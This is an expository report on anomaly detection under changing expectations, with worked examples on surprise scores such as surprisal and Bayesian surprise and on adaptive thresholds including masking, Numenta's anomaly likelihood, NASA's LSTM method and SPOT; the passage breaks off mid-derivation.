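# Anomaly detection with changing expectations, and how surprise-based alarms fail

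## What it means to detect anomalies against an expectation

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit the normal behaviour of their source. Banks use it to catch stolen cards, hospitals to read heart traces, and network operators to notice failing machines. The simplest detector compares each measurement with a limit set in advance. Other detectors compare it with an expectation, which is what a model predicts or treats as normal at that moment, and revise the expectation as the data change.

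Suppose the operator of a web server counts requests by the hour. The counts follow a daily cycle, from about 2,000 at 3 a.m. to about 16,000 at noon, and the whole curve grows by 2 per cent a week. The operator sets an alarm to go off above 18,000. After six weeks of growth, the noon peak passes 18,000, and the alarm starts going off at noon on every busy day. Six weeks after that, the site's database fails at 3 a.m. Client programs that get no answer resend their requests repeatedly, and the hourly count jumps from the usual 2,500 to 9,000. The alarm doesn't go off, because 9,000 is half the limit. The count passes 9,000 every morning as it rises towards noon, so any fixed limit low enough to catch the failure would also set off the alarm on ordinary days.

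A limit drawn around a forecast handles both cases. Brutlag, in *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring*, describes such a system at WebTV, an internet service with more than a million subscribers. It uses a method called Holt-Winters forecasting, which adds up three running estimates:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{baseline} + \text{trend} + \text{seasonal effect}$$

For the web server in week twelve, the baseline might be 11,000 requests an hour and the trend a little over one extra request per hour, small enough to ignore here. The seasonal effect is +9,300 at noon and −8,500 at 3 a.m., so the forecasts are 20,300 and 2,500. The method also keeps a running average of how far past forecasts missed at each time of day. Suppose the typical miss is 1,000 at noon and 250 at 3 a.m. Brutlag's default band extends two typical misses either side of the forecast, so it runs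 from 18,300 to 22,300 at noon and from 2,000 to 3,000 at 3 a.m. An ordinary noon count of 20,600 is inside the band, while a count of 9,000 is far outside it at either time.

### Kinds of anomaly

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, put the idea into a formula. Let $p^+(x)$ be the probability density of an observation $x$ when everything is normal. The anomalies are then the observations for which

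$$p^+(x) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a cutoff low enough that normal behaviour rarely produces such values. For the web server this version is too crude, since 9,000 requests is a perfectly common count over the day as a whole. The density has to depend on the hour as well, $p^+(x \mid t)$, and at 3 a.m. the density at 9,000 is close to nothing.

The literature usually separates three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly is odd whenever it occurs, such as 60,000 requests in one hour on a server that has never received half that many. A contextual anomaly is odd only where or when it occurs, like the 9,000 requests at 3 a.m. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a shopper who spends $100 in most weeks and $1,000 in Christmas week. Spending $1,000 in a July week would be a contextual anomaly, even though the same amount is normal at Christmas. *MSAD*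 (2025), a study of how to choose among detection methods for time series, describes forecasting methods as particularly accurate on contextual anomalies.

A collective anomaly is a sequence that is anomalous as a whole, even though each observation in it may look normal. If the server's counter jams and reports exactly 2,517 for four consecutive night hours, each count is within its band, but the repetition is a sign of a fault. Chandola and colleagues show a heart trace in which a low value, normal in itself, lasts far too long. Checking each value on its own misses these anomalies, so the detector has to score whole stretches of data. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) points out that a detector working on live data can label a stretch only after its last observation has arrived. The label for a 24-hour stretch therefore comes 23 hours after its first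 count.

### Novelty, unfamiliar inputs and shifted data

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) complain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the subtle differences between several neighbouring terms often confuse readers and practitioners. Usage varies from paper to paper, but the distinctions are still useful because the cases they separate call for different reactions.

A novelty is an observation from a new region of normal behaviour. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a detector of non-cats, for which a dog is an anomaly and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. Both have low probability under the old expectation, and the same methods find both, but a novelty, unlike an anomaly, is a reason to update the model. On the web server, a new phone app that fetches its data at 3 a.m. might produce a novelty by pushing the count to 9,000 every night from its release onwards.

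An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the one that produced the training data. The term is used mostly for machine-learning systems that sort inputs into known categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. A second example, which is easier to overlook, is a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. The car's designers meant it to handle that sign, but the sign-reading model may never have learned it.

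Distribution shift means that the data a model now receives differ, as a whole, from the data it learned from. We write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the outcome the model predicts.

- In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays put. Hodge and colleagues cite a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pictures are darker.
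- In label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes $p(y)$ change while each outcome goes on looking the same, so $p(x \mid y)$ is constant. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained on patients of whom 0.1 per cent are ill. In January it suddenly classes 5 per cent of chest X-rays as pneumonia, because there is an outbreak.
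- In concept drift, the relation $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes over time. An example in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) is a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and, after 2020, label COVID-19.

These categories can overlap. Suppose, with invented rates, that 80 per cent of pneumonia patients cough and 10 per cent of everyone else does. If an outbreak raises the prevalence of pneumonia from 0.1 to 5 per cent, a coughing patient's chance of having it rises from 0.8 to about 30 per cent. This is label shift, because prevalence changes while the cough rate in each group stays the same. It is also concept drift under the broad definition in *Drift Happens* (2026), which includes any change in $p(y \mid x)$, here the probability of pneumonia given a cough.

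Concept drift is also the kind that matters most in the web server example, where the input is the hour and the outcome is the number of requests. Every day has the same 24 hours, so the inputs cannot shift. When the phone app appears, the expected traffic at 3 a.m. changes, and a model that never updated would be wrong every night from then on.

### The detector loop

Detectors that work against an expectation run the same cycle for every observation. With the night of the database failure as the case:

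1. A model built from reference data, meaning the past observations used for comparison, supplies the expectation: 2,500 requests, with a typical miss of 250.
2. The new count arrives, and the detector computes a surprise score, a number for how far the observation departs from the expectation. Here it is (9,000 − 2,500) / 250 = 26. Other scores work from probabilities, such as surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observation) and Bayesian surprise (how much the observation changes the model's beliefs).
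3. The detector compares the score with a threshold, in this case 2.
4. If the score is higher, an alarm goes to a person or to another program. Hodge and colleagues list the usual consequences for an autonomous machine: a human steps in, the machine falls back to a safe mode, or engineers revise the data and the model.
5. The model takes in the new observation and updates the expectation.

The last step lets the band follow the server's growth, but it also lets a failure distort the band. Suppose each update moves both the expected count and the typical miss a tenth of the way towards the latest value. The failure raises the 3 a.m. expectation from 2,500 to 3,150 and the typical miss from 250 to 875. The next night's band then runs from 1,400 to 4,900, so a smaller failure that produced 4,500 requests would raise no alarm. A change gradual enough to stay inside the band can also distort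 it this way, without ever raising an alarm.

### Measuring a detector

The false alarm rate is the share of normal observations, or of normal periods, on which the detector raises an alarm. Even a low rate can produce too many false alarms to handle when there is a lot of data. At one per cent, a single hourly series produces a false alarm roughly every four days, but an operator who watches a thousand such series gets 240 a day. Chandola and colleagues describe the same problem in network intrusion detection, where the data run to millions of items and a few per cent of false alarms can overwhelm an analyst.

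Detection delay, the time between a change and the first alarm it causes, trades off against false alarms. Brutlag found that raising an alarm for every count outside the band often gave too many false positives, so the WebTV system raises one only after repeated violations, by default seven within a window of nine observations. With a count every five minutes, the alarm comes at least half an hour after the first violation, which may be too late to be useful for a brief overload.

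A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. Suppose three anomalies score 26, 3 and 1.5, and four normal hours score 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.1. The anomaly has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With the threshold at 2, however, the detector misses one of the three anomalies and raises an alarm on one of the four normal hours. A good AUROC means that the scores are in roughly the right order, but it doesn't measure whether the alarms are tolerable or how long they are delayed.

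### Unexpected and important

These methods measure how unexpected an observation is, but the operator wants to know whether it matters. Chandola and colleagues treat interest to the analyst as part of what makes something an anomaly, whereas the formula from Ruff and colleagues contains only a probability. A detector can compute or estimate that probability, but it reflects the analyst's interests only through someone's choice of what to measure and where to set the threshold.

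A detector can fail in two ways, one of which is to raise an alarm about something new but harmless. Ruff and colleagues mention the warning that someone is trying to log in to your account, sent when you are reading your own e-mail in a hotel on a business trip. Brutlag describes a real case from 31 May 2000, when traffic on a link between two WebTV data centres dropped to zero in the early morning, jumped, and then stayed above its expected band for about two hours at a stretch, twice in one day. Scheduled downtime caused the drop and the first jump. If it also caused the later rise, Brutlag writes, the technician would regard the alert as a false positive, even though the model had correctly identified an unusual day.

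The other error is to raise no alarm when something is wrong. Suppose a faulty update makes the web server answer every request with a blank page, and visitors keep arriving at the usual rate for the first few hours. The request count matches the forecast, so the surprise score stays near zero even though the site is useless. Better forecasting of the count will not help; the operator needs a different measurement, such as the share of requests that succeed. *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, an evaluation on traffic from an internet provider's backbone network, reports good detection with well-chosen methods, but finds that the relevance of the detected anomalies to the operator depends mainly on which metrics and which parts of the traffic the detector monitors. Attackers make missed anomalies more likely because, as Chandola and colleagues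 note, they adapt their behaviour to look normal.

A better score cannot fully fix this. The database failure and the new phone app both put 9,000 requests into the 3 a.m. hour, so both score 26 on the first night, and the count alone cannot distinguish them. Brutlag suggests using the detector only to pick out cases for a technician to judge.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, split monitoring into two statistical tests. The first checks whether the data now differ from the data before deployment, and the second checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than its users have declared acceptable. If a hospital's patients grow older but the model stays as accurate, the first test should come out positive and the second negative. The second test is the one a doctor cares about, but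 it is harder to run because it needs the true diagnoses, which are often late, expensive or missing.

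## How surprise is calculated

The failed database's score of 26 came from dividing the miss by the typical miss, one of the simplest formulas in use. Other detectors calculate a score from probabilities, from the error in a neural network's copy of its input, or from the change in a model's beliefs. Researchers call all of these surprise, but an event can score high on one and close to zero on another.

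### Forecast error and surprisal

The standardised forecast error needs the observation $x$, the forecast $\hat{x}$ and the spread $s$ of past forecast errors, usually their standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \hat{x}}{s}$$

The score is proportional to the forecast error and has no units, so an operator can compare scores for request counts with scores for temperatures. It takes little computation, but it ignores the shape of the distribution. Suppose a server spends half its time idle, with no requests, and half busy, with 10,000 requests an hour. If the forecast is the average, 5,000, the score is lowest for a count of 5,000, even though that count never occurs in normal operation.

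Surprisal uses the whole predicted distribution:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\ln p(x \mid \text{past data})$$

A model that has learned the server's two states gives 5,000 a tiny probability, so its surprisal, the negative log-probability, is high. The unit is the nat for the natural logarithm and the bit for base 2. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, or one bit, and a one-in-a-million event has 13.8 nats. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* warns that researchers also use the word loosely for other measures, such as violated expectations in general, so a published "surprisal" is not always a negative log-probability.

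If the predicted distribution is a bell curve (a Gaussian), the two scores are closely related:

$$\text{surprisal} = \frac{z^2}{2} + \ln\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

When the spread is constant, the second term is too, so both scores rank observations in the same order. The rankings can differ when the spread varies. The typical miss on the web server was 1,000 at noon and 250 at 3 a.m. If we treat these as standard deviations, a noon count exactly on forecast has a surprisal of 7.8 nats, while a 3 a.m. count that misses by one and a half times the typical amount has 7.6. The noon count scores higher, despite matching the forecast, because more counts are plausible at noon, so each one is less probable. For continuous measurements, surprisal also depends on the units, so switching from centimetres to millimetres adds 2.3 nats to every score.

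### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, which holds fewer numbers than the input does. If $f$ is the half that compresses and $g$ the half that expands, the reconstruction error is

$$\lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

The copy, unlike a forecast, comes after the observation, so the score measures whether the input has the same internal structure as the training data, not whether anyone could have predicted it.

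Suppose the web server logs two numbers an hour, requests received and replies sent, both in thousands. They are normally equal, so an autoencoder with a single number in the middle can learn to store their average and output it twice. It reproduces an ordinary noon reading of (16, 16) exactly, for an error of 0. If the server drops two thirds of its requests and logs (9, 3), the network stores 6 and outputs (6, 6), for an error of 9 + 9 = 18. But (9, 9) at 3 a.m. also has an error of 0, and so does an absurd (500, 500). Deep autoencoders don't behave this neatly outside the range of their training data, but the error formula still leaves out how common a reading is, either overall or for the time of day.

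*The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the sum of squared errors equals a negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, if every value has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one. For an autoencoder, this is the surprisal of the input given the stored code. It doesn't include how unusual the code itself is, so (500, 500) goes undetected. The assumption of equal noise also matters because, in a camera image, leaves moving in the wind can contribute more error than a small intruder.

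### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from beliefs, meaning a probability for each hypothesis $M$ about how the data arise. The probabilities before the observation are the prior, and Bayes' theorem turns them into the posterior. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

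$$\text{Bayesian surprise} = \int p(M \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(M \mid x)}{p(M)}\,dM$$

Bayesian surprise is zero if an observation leaves the detector's beliefs unchanged, however improbable the observation was. To compute it, a detector needs the full set of beliefs before and after the observation, which a plain forecasting method doesn't provide. The quantity was in use before it had this name, and *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) traces it to 1995 work on rewards for curious machines.

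Itti and Baldi tested the score on eye movements. Eight people watched video clips of street scenes, television and games, and 72 per cent of their gaze shifts went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise. When all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot, the figure was 84 per cent. The score predicted gaze better than five alternatives, including one based on outliers. This is good evidence that the score measures what attracts people's gaze, but the experiment didn't test whether they were looking at anything important.

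### One reading, two models

Suppose a sensor's readings scatter around an unknown mean, with noise of standard deviation 10. A model estimates the mean at 100, and then a reading of 130 arrives. In one version of the model, the estimate has a standard deviation of 4. In a second version, which has had much more data, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.

The variance of the predicted reading is the noise variance plus the belief variance, so 116 for the less certain model and 101 for the confident one. For the less certain model,

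$$\text{surprisal} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi \cdot 116) + \frac{30^2}{2 \cdot 116} = 3.30 + 3.88 = 7.18 \text{ nats}$$

The same sum for the confident model gives 7.68.

For Bayesian surprise we need the updated belief. The mean moves towards the reading by a fraction of the miss, the belief variance divided by the total variance. That is 16/116 of 30 for the less certain model, which takes the mean to 104.1 and narrows the belief to a standard deviation of 3.7. With $m$ and $s$ now standing for the mean and standard deviation of the belief, and $m'$ and $s'$ for their updated values,

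$$\text{Bayesian surprise} = \ln\frac{s}{s'} + \frac{s'^2 + (m'-m)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2} = 0.07 + 0.97 - 0.50 = 0.54 \text{ nats}$$

The confident model moves its mean by only 1/101 of the miss, and its Bayesian surprise is 0.04.

| | Belief s.d. 4 | Belief s.d. 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised forecast error | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Surprisal (nats) | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Updated mean | 104.1 | 100.3 |
| Bayesian surprise (nats) | 0.54 | 0.04 |

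The reading is about equally improbable under both models, but it changes the confident model's beliefs far less because that model treats nearly the whole miss as noise. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* explains the difference with an identity in which surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and the misfit that remains after the update. Surprisal is 7.175 = 0.540 + 6.635 for the less certain model and 7.682 = 0.044 + 7.638 for the confident one.

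Published surprise values are comparable only if they are calculated with the divergence in the same direction. Itti and Baldi measure it from posterior to prior, as this report does. Other papers reverse the order, which turns 0.54 into 0.63.

### Eighteen definitions

In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) collected 18 definitions, mostly from research on the brain, and worked out when they are interchangeable. They counted two scores as indistinguishable if one is always a strictly increasing function of the other, since both then give the same ranking.

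When predictions are Gaussian with a fixed spread, squared forecast error and surprisal are equivalent because each can be calculated from the other. Bayesian surprise cannot be calculated from surprisal alone. Forecast error depends on a single best guess of the next observation, surprisal on the probability of what occurred, and Bayesian surprise on the whole distribution of beliefs.

The taxonomy also includes Bayes Factor surprise, a score designed to detect changes. It divides the probability of the observation under a fresh starting belief by its probability under the current belief. Suppose the fresh belief about the sensor's mean is wide, centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 50. The reading of 130 is then 8.6 times as probable under the fresh belief as under the less certain model, and 14 times as probable as under the confident one. The same reading therefore gives the confident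 model a higher Bayes Factor surprise but a lower Bayesian surprise than the less certain model.

The two scores differ because the confident model treats the mean as fixed, so it cannot account for a jump in the mean. If we give it a 1 per cent chance, at every reading, that the mean has just jumped to a value drawn from the wide belief, its Bayesian surprise at 130 rises from 0.04 to about 0.41. A low Bayesian surprise may therefore mean only that the model had no way to represent what happened.

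In practice the scores can still agree. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* compared networks' surprise at video sequences that violated physical expectations with their surprise at ordinary ones. Replacing squared error with a divergence between beliefs changed the results only slightly. But those beliefs were about the hidden state behind each sequence, whereas the belief in the sensor example is about a lasting property of the source. A detector's designer has to decide which of these the detector's beliefs should be about.

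### Noise that never becomes predictable

Some variation is unpredictable however good the model is. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, so every toss has a surprisal of one bit. Any particular run of twenty tosses has a probability of about one in a million, but that does not make it an anomaly. If a sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 10 and the model knows its mean exactly, the squared forecast error still averages 100 and surprisal averages 3.7 nats. With a standard deviation of 100, the averages are 10,000 and 6.0 nats. A detector that ranks its sources by either score will therefore keep the noisiest ones at the top permanently.

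Standardising partly solves this problem by dividing each prediction error by that source's own spread, so the squared score averages 1 for both sensors. This works only while the spread is steady, because a burst of noise will exceed any spread estimated in a quiet period. A real change on the noisier sensor must also be ten times as large as one on the quieter sensor to get the same score.

The failure is best known from research on curiosity-driven agents, programs that learn by trial and error and earn a reward for reaching situations they predict badly. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used squared forecast error as this reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. In many of the games, the agents learned to score well without receiving the score as a reward.

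Noise caused no visible trouble in the games, so Burda and colleagues built a maze where they expected it to cause some. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room farthest from a goal worth one point. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. They measured the average reward from the goal during training, with and without the television, for two ways of encoding the image. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents reached the goal consistently with enough training.

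One of the two encodings favours the parts of the image that the agent's own actions affect. In principle this filters out some outside noise, but here the agent held the remote control, so its actions affected the noise. The experiment covers one maze, so it shows that the trap exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. Burda and colleagues add that the trap doesn't require true randomness, because a model that is too simple, learns badly or receives only part of the relevant information will also keep making errors.

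Later researchers have mostly tried to change what the agent is rewarded for. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem, and proposes rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of the size of their error. Predictions of a random channel don't improve with practice, so in theory the agent stops being rewarded for watching the television.

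In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that the surprisal reward itself attracts an agent to noise, and would do so even if the agent learned perfectly. They imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display blank. Play reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps showing random colours on the display, generated by a rule the agent already knows.

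Either way, the first symbol has an expected surprisal of two bits. After that, the live display adds another bit each time it updates, while the blank one adds none. Viteri and colleagues show that if later rewards are discounted at any fixed rate, every policy that maximises surprisal skips the inspection.

An ordinary detector doesn't select its own data, so noise can't divert it from other data. Noise can still lead an operator to investigate the wrong source.

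### Whether Bayesian surprise solves the problem

The random colours have no Bayesian surprise, because they don't change any beliefs about the machine. Itti and Baldi similarly observe that in video, a shower of randomly coloured pixels keeps setting off simple feature detectors but soon stops being surprising, as does a light that keeps blinking. Bayesian surprise also fades for steady noise in the sensor example, as its inventors hoped. The average for the $n$th reading from a steady source is about $1/(2n)$ nats. By the thousandth reading it is down to 0.0005, while surprisal still averages 3.7.

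This depends on the beliefs settling, and a detector that follows changing data can't let them settle completely. If it discounts old readings so that each new one moves the mean by a tenth of the prediction error, steady noise keeps producing about 0.05 nats of surprise per reading, slightly more than the confident model's response to a reading of 130.

Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs can also lead it to choose less informative observations. Viteri and colleagues construct cases in which the policy with the highest total reward is not the most informative one, because the total can depend on both the amount of evidence and how it is split between updates. They prove that information gain, summed without discounting, avoids this problem if there are finitely many possible worlds and each starts with a positive probability.

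A more serious limitation for monitoring is that Bayesian surprise depends on which hypotheses the model contains. Itti and Baldi discuss an observation that is very improbable under two competing hypotheses. It is a strong outlier, but its Bayesian surprise is small because it doesn't favour either hypothesis, and they regard an outlier detector's response to it as a false positive. That is reasonable if one of the hypotheses is true, but an operator has to worry about the case where both are false.

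Suppose a server model has two hypotheses, an ordinary night and a busy night, and tonight's log has a probability of one in a million under both. The surprisal is 13.8 nats and the Bayesian surprise is zero. Now suppose the model also includes a third hypothesis, a database failure, with a prior probability of one in a thousand, under which the log has a probability of one in ten. The posterior probability of a failure is 99 per cent, Bayesian surprise rises to 6.8 nats, and surprisal falls to 9.2 nats. The log is the same in both calculations, so Bayesian surprise rose only because someone had thought to include database failures in the model. Surprisal is therefore safer for detecting failures that nobody has anticipated.

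Bayesian surprise also fades when the repeated event is harmful. Psychologists call a declining response to a repeated stimulus habituation, and *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* represents it as this decline in Bayesian surprise. Habituation is the right response to a harmless blinking light, but the calculation is the same for a database that fails every night. Suppose that every reading of 130 means damage to a machine, and that the less certain model receives ten of them in a row. The Bayesian surprise of the first three is 0.54, 0.36 and 0.25 nats, and by the tenth it is 0.045. Surprisal also falls, from 7.2 to 4.0, because the estimated mean has risen to 118 by then.

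### Harm that looks ordinary

A different surprise score doesn't help detect harmful events that leave nothing unusual in the data, like the web server's blank pages. Modirshanechi and colleagues define a surprise measure as a function of the observation, the available cues (such as the hour of day) and the current belief. Harm is not an input, so on the first night each of the 18 definitions would give the database failure the same score as the new phone app.

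Suppose a cracked bearing moves the sensor's reading to 104. For the less certain model, the standardised error is 0.37, and about seven in ten normal readings fall further from 100. Surprisal is 3.4 nats, barely above its minimum of 3.3, and Bayesian surprise is 0.015. Reconstruction error can also be low during a fault. A server sending blank pages at noon still logs 16,000 requests and 16,000 replies, so the autoencoder reproduces the input (16, 16), in thousands, without error.

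These low scores are calculated correctly, since a reading of 104 is ordinary for this sensor. A poor model can make matters worse by giving high probability to unusual things. For example, neural networks that model images can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the ones they learned from. But even a perfect model would give the bearing and the blank pages low scores. If the crack keeps the readings around 104, a detector that adds up evidence over many readings may eventually detect the crack.

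## Setting the threshold from recent scores

Whether a surprisal of 7 nats or a reconstruction error of 18 should raise an alarm depends on the scores the detector produces on ordinary days, and those can change. If a web server's traffic becomes more erratic before Christmas, the forecast errors grow even though nothing is wrong. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, point out that detectors built for stable normal data misclassify normal data as anomalous when it shifts.

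A common remedy is to calculate the threshold from recent scores, so that it rises and falls with them. Detectors often update the expectation too, but that is a separate step with its own problems.

### Rolling mean and standard deviation

The simplest moving threshold is

$$\text{threshold} = m + k s$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a recent window, and $k$ is a number the operator chooses, often 3. Suppose a detector keeps the last 24 hourly scores, which average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The threshold is then 1.9. If the traffic becomes more erratic and the scores settle at an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold moves to 3.0 within about a day, and nobody has to reset it.

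The window should exclude the score under test, because an extreme score inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. If a window of ten scores includes the one under test, that score cannot lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a detector with $k = 3$ would never raise an alarm.

### Masking

The same inflation affects later scores. Suppose a fault on the server produces scores of 6.0, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0 in four consecutive hours. The table shows the threshold at the start of each hour for the rule above and for a version based on medians.

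| Hour | Score | Mean-based threshold | Median-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The mean-based rule raises an alarm in the first hour but misses the next three, even though their scores are all more than twice the original threshold. This effect, which statisticians call masking, also hides unrelated faults because the score of 6.0 stays in the window for a full day.

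The median-based rule replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median absolute deviation. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the scores from their own median, and the factor 1.48 makes the two measures of spread agree for a bell curve, the distribution assumed for the normal scores in the table. A few extreme values barely move a median, so the threshold rises only from 1.9 to 2.1 and the rule catches all four hours. This protection fails once anomalies fill half the window. The rule also fails if more than half of the scores are identical, because the spread is then zero and any higher score raises an alarm.

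Another option is to keep flagged scores out of the window, so the threshold stays at about 1.9 throughout the fault. But if a harmless change in traffic permanently raises ordinary scores to around 2.5, every new score triggers an alarm and is excluded, so the threshold never adjusts. The mean-based rule would have adapted within a day. A detector that excludes flagged scores therefore needs some way to start including them, such as a technician's decision or a time limit on the exclusion.

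### Numenta's anomaly likelihood

Numenta, a Californian company that develops machine learning modelled on the brain, compares two averages of the scores. Ahmad, Lavin and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Unsupervised Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data*. A long window supplies the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and a much shorter window supplies a recent average $\tilde{m}$. The anomaly likelihood is

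$$L = 1 - Q\!\left(\frac{\tilde{m} - m}{s}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $z$. The detector raises an alarm when $L$ reaches $1 - \varepsilon$, for a very small $\varepsilon$ such as 0.00001.

Suppose the scores average 0.20 over the long window, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the short window holds ten scores. A single score of 0.65 among nine of 0.20 raises the recent average to 0.245, which gives $L = 0.67$ and doesn't trigger an alarm. Ten scores of 0.65 in a row give $L = 0.999997$, which triggers one. The method suits sources that are always hard to predict, such as the noisy sensors of the previous section, because it reacts to scores that are higher than usual for that source.

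Despite its name, $L$ isn't a calibrated probability. The formula divides by the spread of single scores, but an average of ten independent scores varies only about a third as much. Real scores are also rarely independent or bell-shaped. So $\varepsilon$ has to be tuned and can't be read as the false alarm rate. Masking affects this method too, but more slowly, because only a long burst changes the statistics of the long window.

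### The NASA telemetry method

In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018) needed thresholds for spacecraft with thousands of measurement channels. At the time, most of the aerospace industry relied on fixed limits that engineers defined and maintained by hand. The researchers trained a separate LSTM, a neural network for sequences, on each channel to predict the channel's next value from earlier values and the commands sent to the spacecraft.

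The method then finds anomalies in five steps:

1. Calculate the absolute error of each prediction.
2. Smooth the errors with a weighted average that favours recent ones, because the networks often miss abrupt but normal changes and produce brief spikes.
3. List candidate thresholds $m + zs$, where $m$ and $s$ describe the smoothed errors and $z$ runs from 2 to 10.
4. For each candidate, delete the errors above it and see how much the mean and standard deviation fall. Choose the candidate with the highest value of

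$$\frac{\Delta m / m + \Delta s / s}{(\text{errors above}) + (\text{separate stretches above})^2}$$

5. Prune the result. Sort the peak errors of the flagged stretches from highest to lowest, followed by the highest unflagged error, and look at the drop from each to the next. Stretches after the last large drop become normal again.

The numerator in step 4 raises the ratio for a threshold that separates a few extreme errors from the rest, and the denominator lowers it for one that flags too much. Hundman and colleagues illustrate the pruning step with two flagged stretches whose errors peak at 0.01396 and 0.01072, and a highest normal error of 0.00994. With a minimum drop of 10 per cent, the first stretch remains an anomaly because the next peak is 23 per cent lower, but the second is reclassified as normal because the highest normal error is only 7 per cent lower.

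The test data came from the Curiosity rover on Mars and SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. Experts had labelled the anomalies using mission reports. Hundman and colleagues reported a precision of 87.5 per cent (the share of flagged stretches that were real anomalies) and a recall of 80 per cent (the share of real anomalies found). Without pruning, precision was 49 per cent and recall 85 per cent, so pruning removed most of the false alarms but also a few real anomalies. They counted an anomaly as found if a flagged stretch overlapped any part of it, however late.

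The method reduces masking but can't rule it out, because anomalies still inflate the standard deviation used to calculate the candidate thresholds. After the first three faulty hours in the table above, the lowest candidate, with $z = 2$, would be 4.1, so without smoothing, no candidate could flag the hour that scored 4.0. With a longer history, three anomalies would raise the candidates much less.

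### SPOT and DSPOT

An operator who wants one false alarm in 10,000 observations can't simply read the threshold off a few thousand past scores, because the right value may be higher than any of them. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, estimate it from the shape of the tail. Their method, SPOT (streaming peaks over threshold), relies on a theorem that for most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level $t$ approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. For an excess of $y$,

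$$P(X - t > y \mid X > t) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Multiplying this by the observed share of scores above $t$, setting the product equal to the desired alarm probability and solving for the threshold gives

$$z_q = t + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

- $z_q$ is the alarm threshold.
- $q$ is the probability that a normal score exceeds it, which the operator chooses.
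- $t$ is the level where the tail begins, for example the 98th percentile of an initial sample.
- $n$ is the number of scores so far, and $N_t$ is the number of them above $t$.
- $\sigma$ is the scale of the fitted curve, and $\xi$ is its shape. A larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail, with more very large values.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 scores exceed $t = 4$, and the fit gives $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\xi = 0.1$. For $q = 0.0001$, the threshold is

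$$4 + \frac{0.5}{0.1}\left[0.005^{-0.1} - 1\right] = 7.5$$

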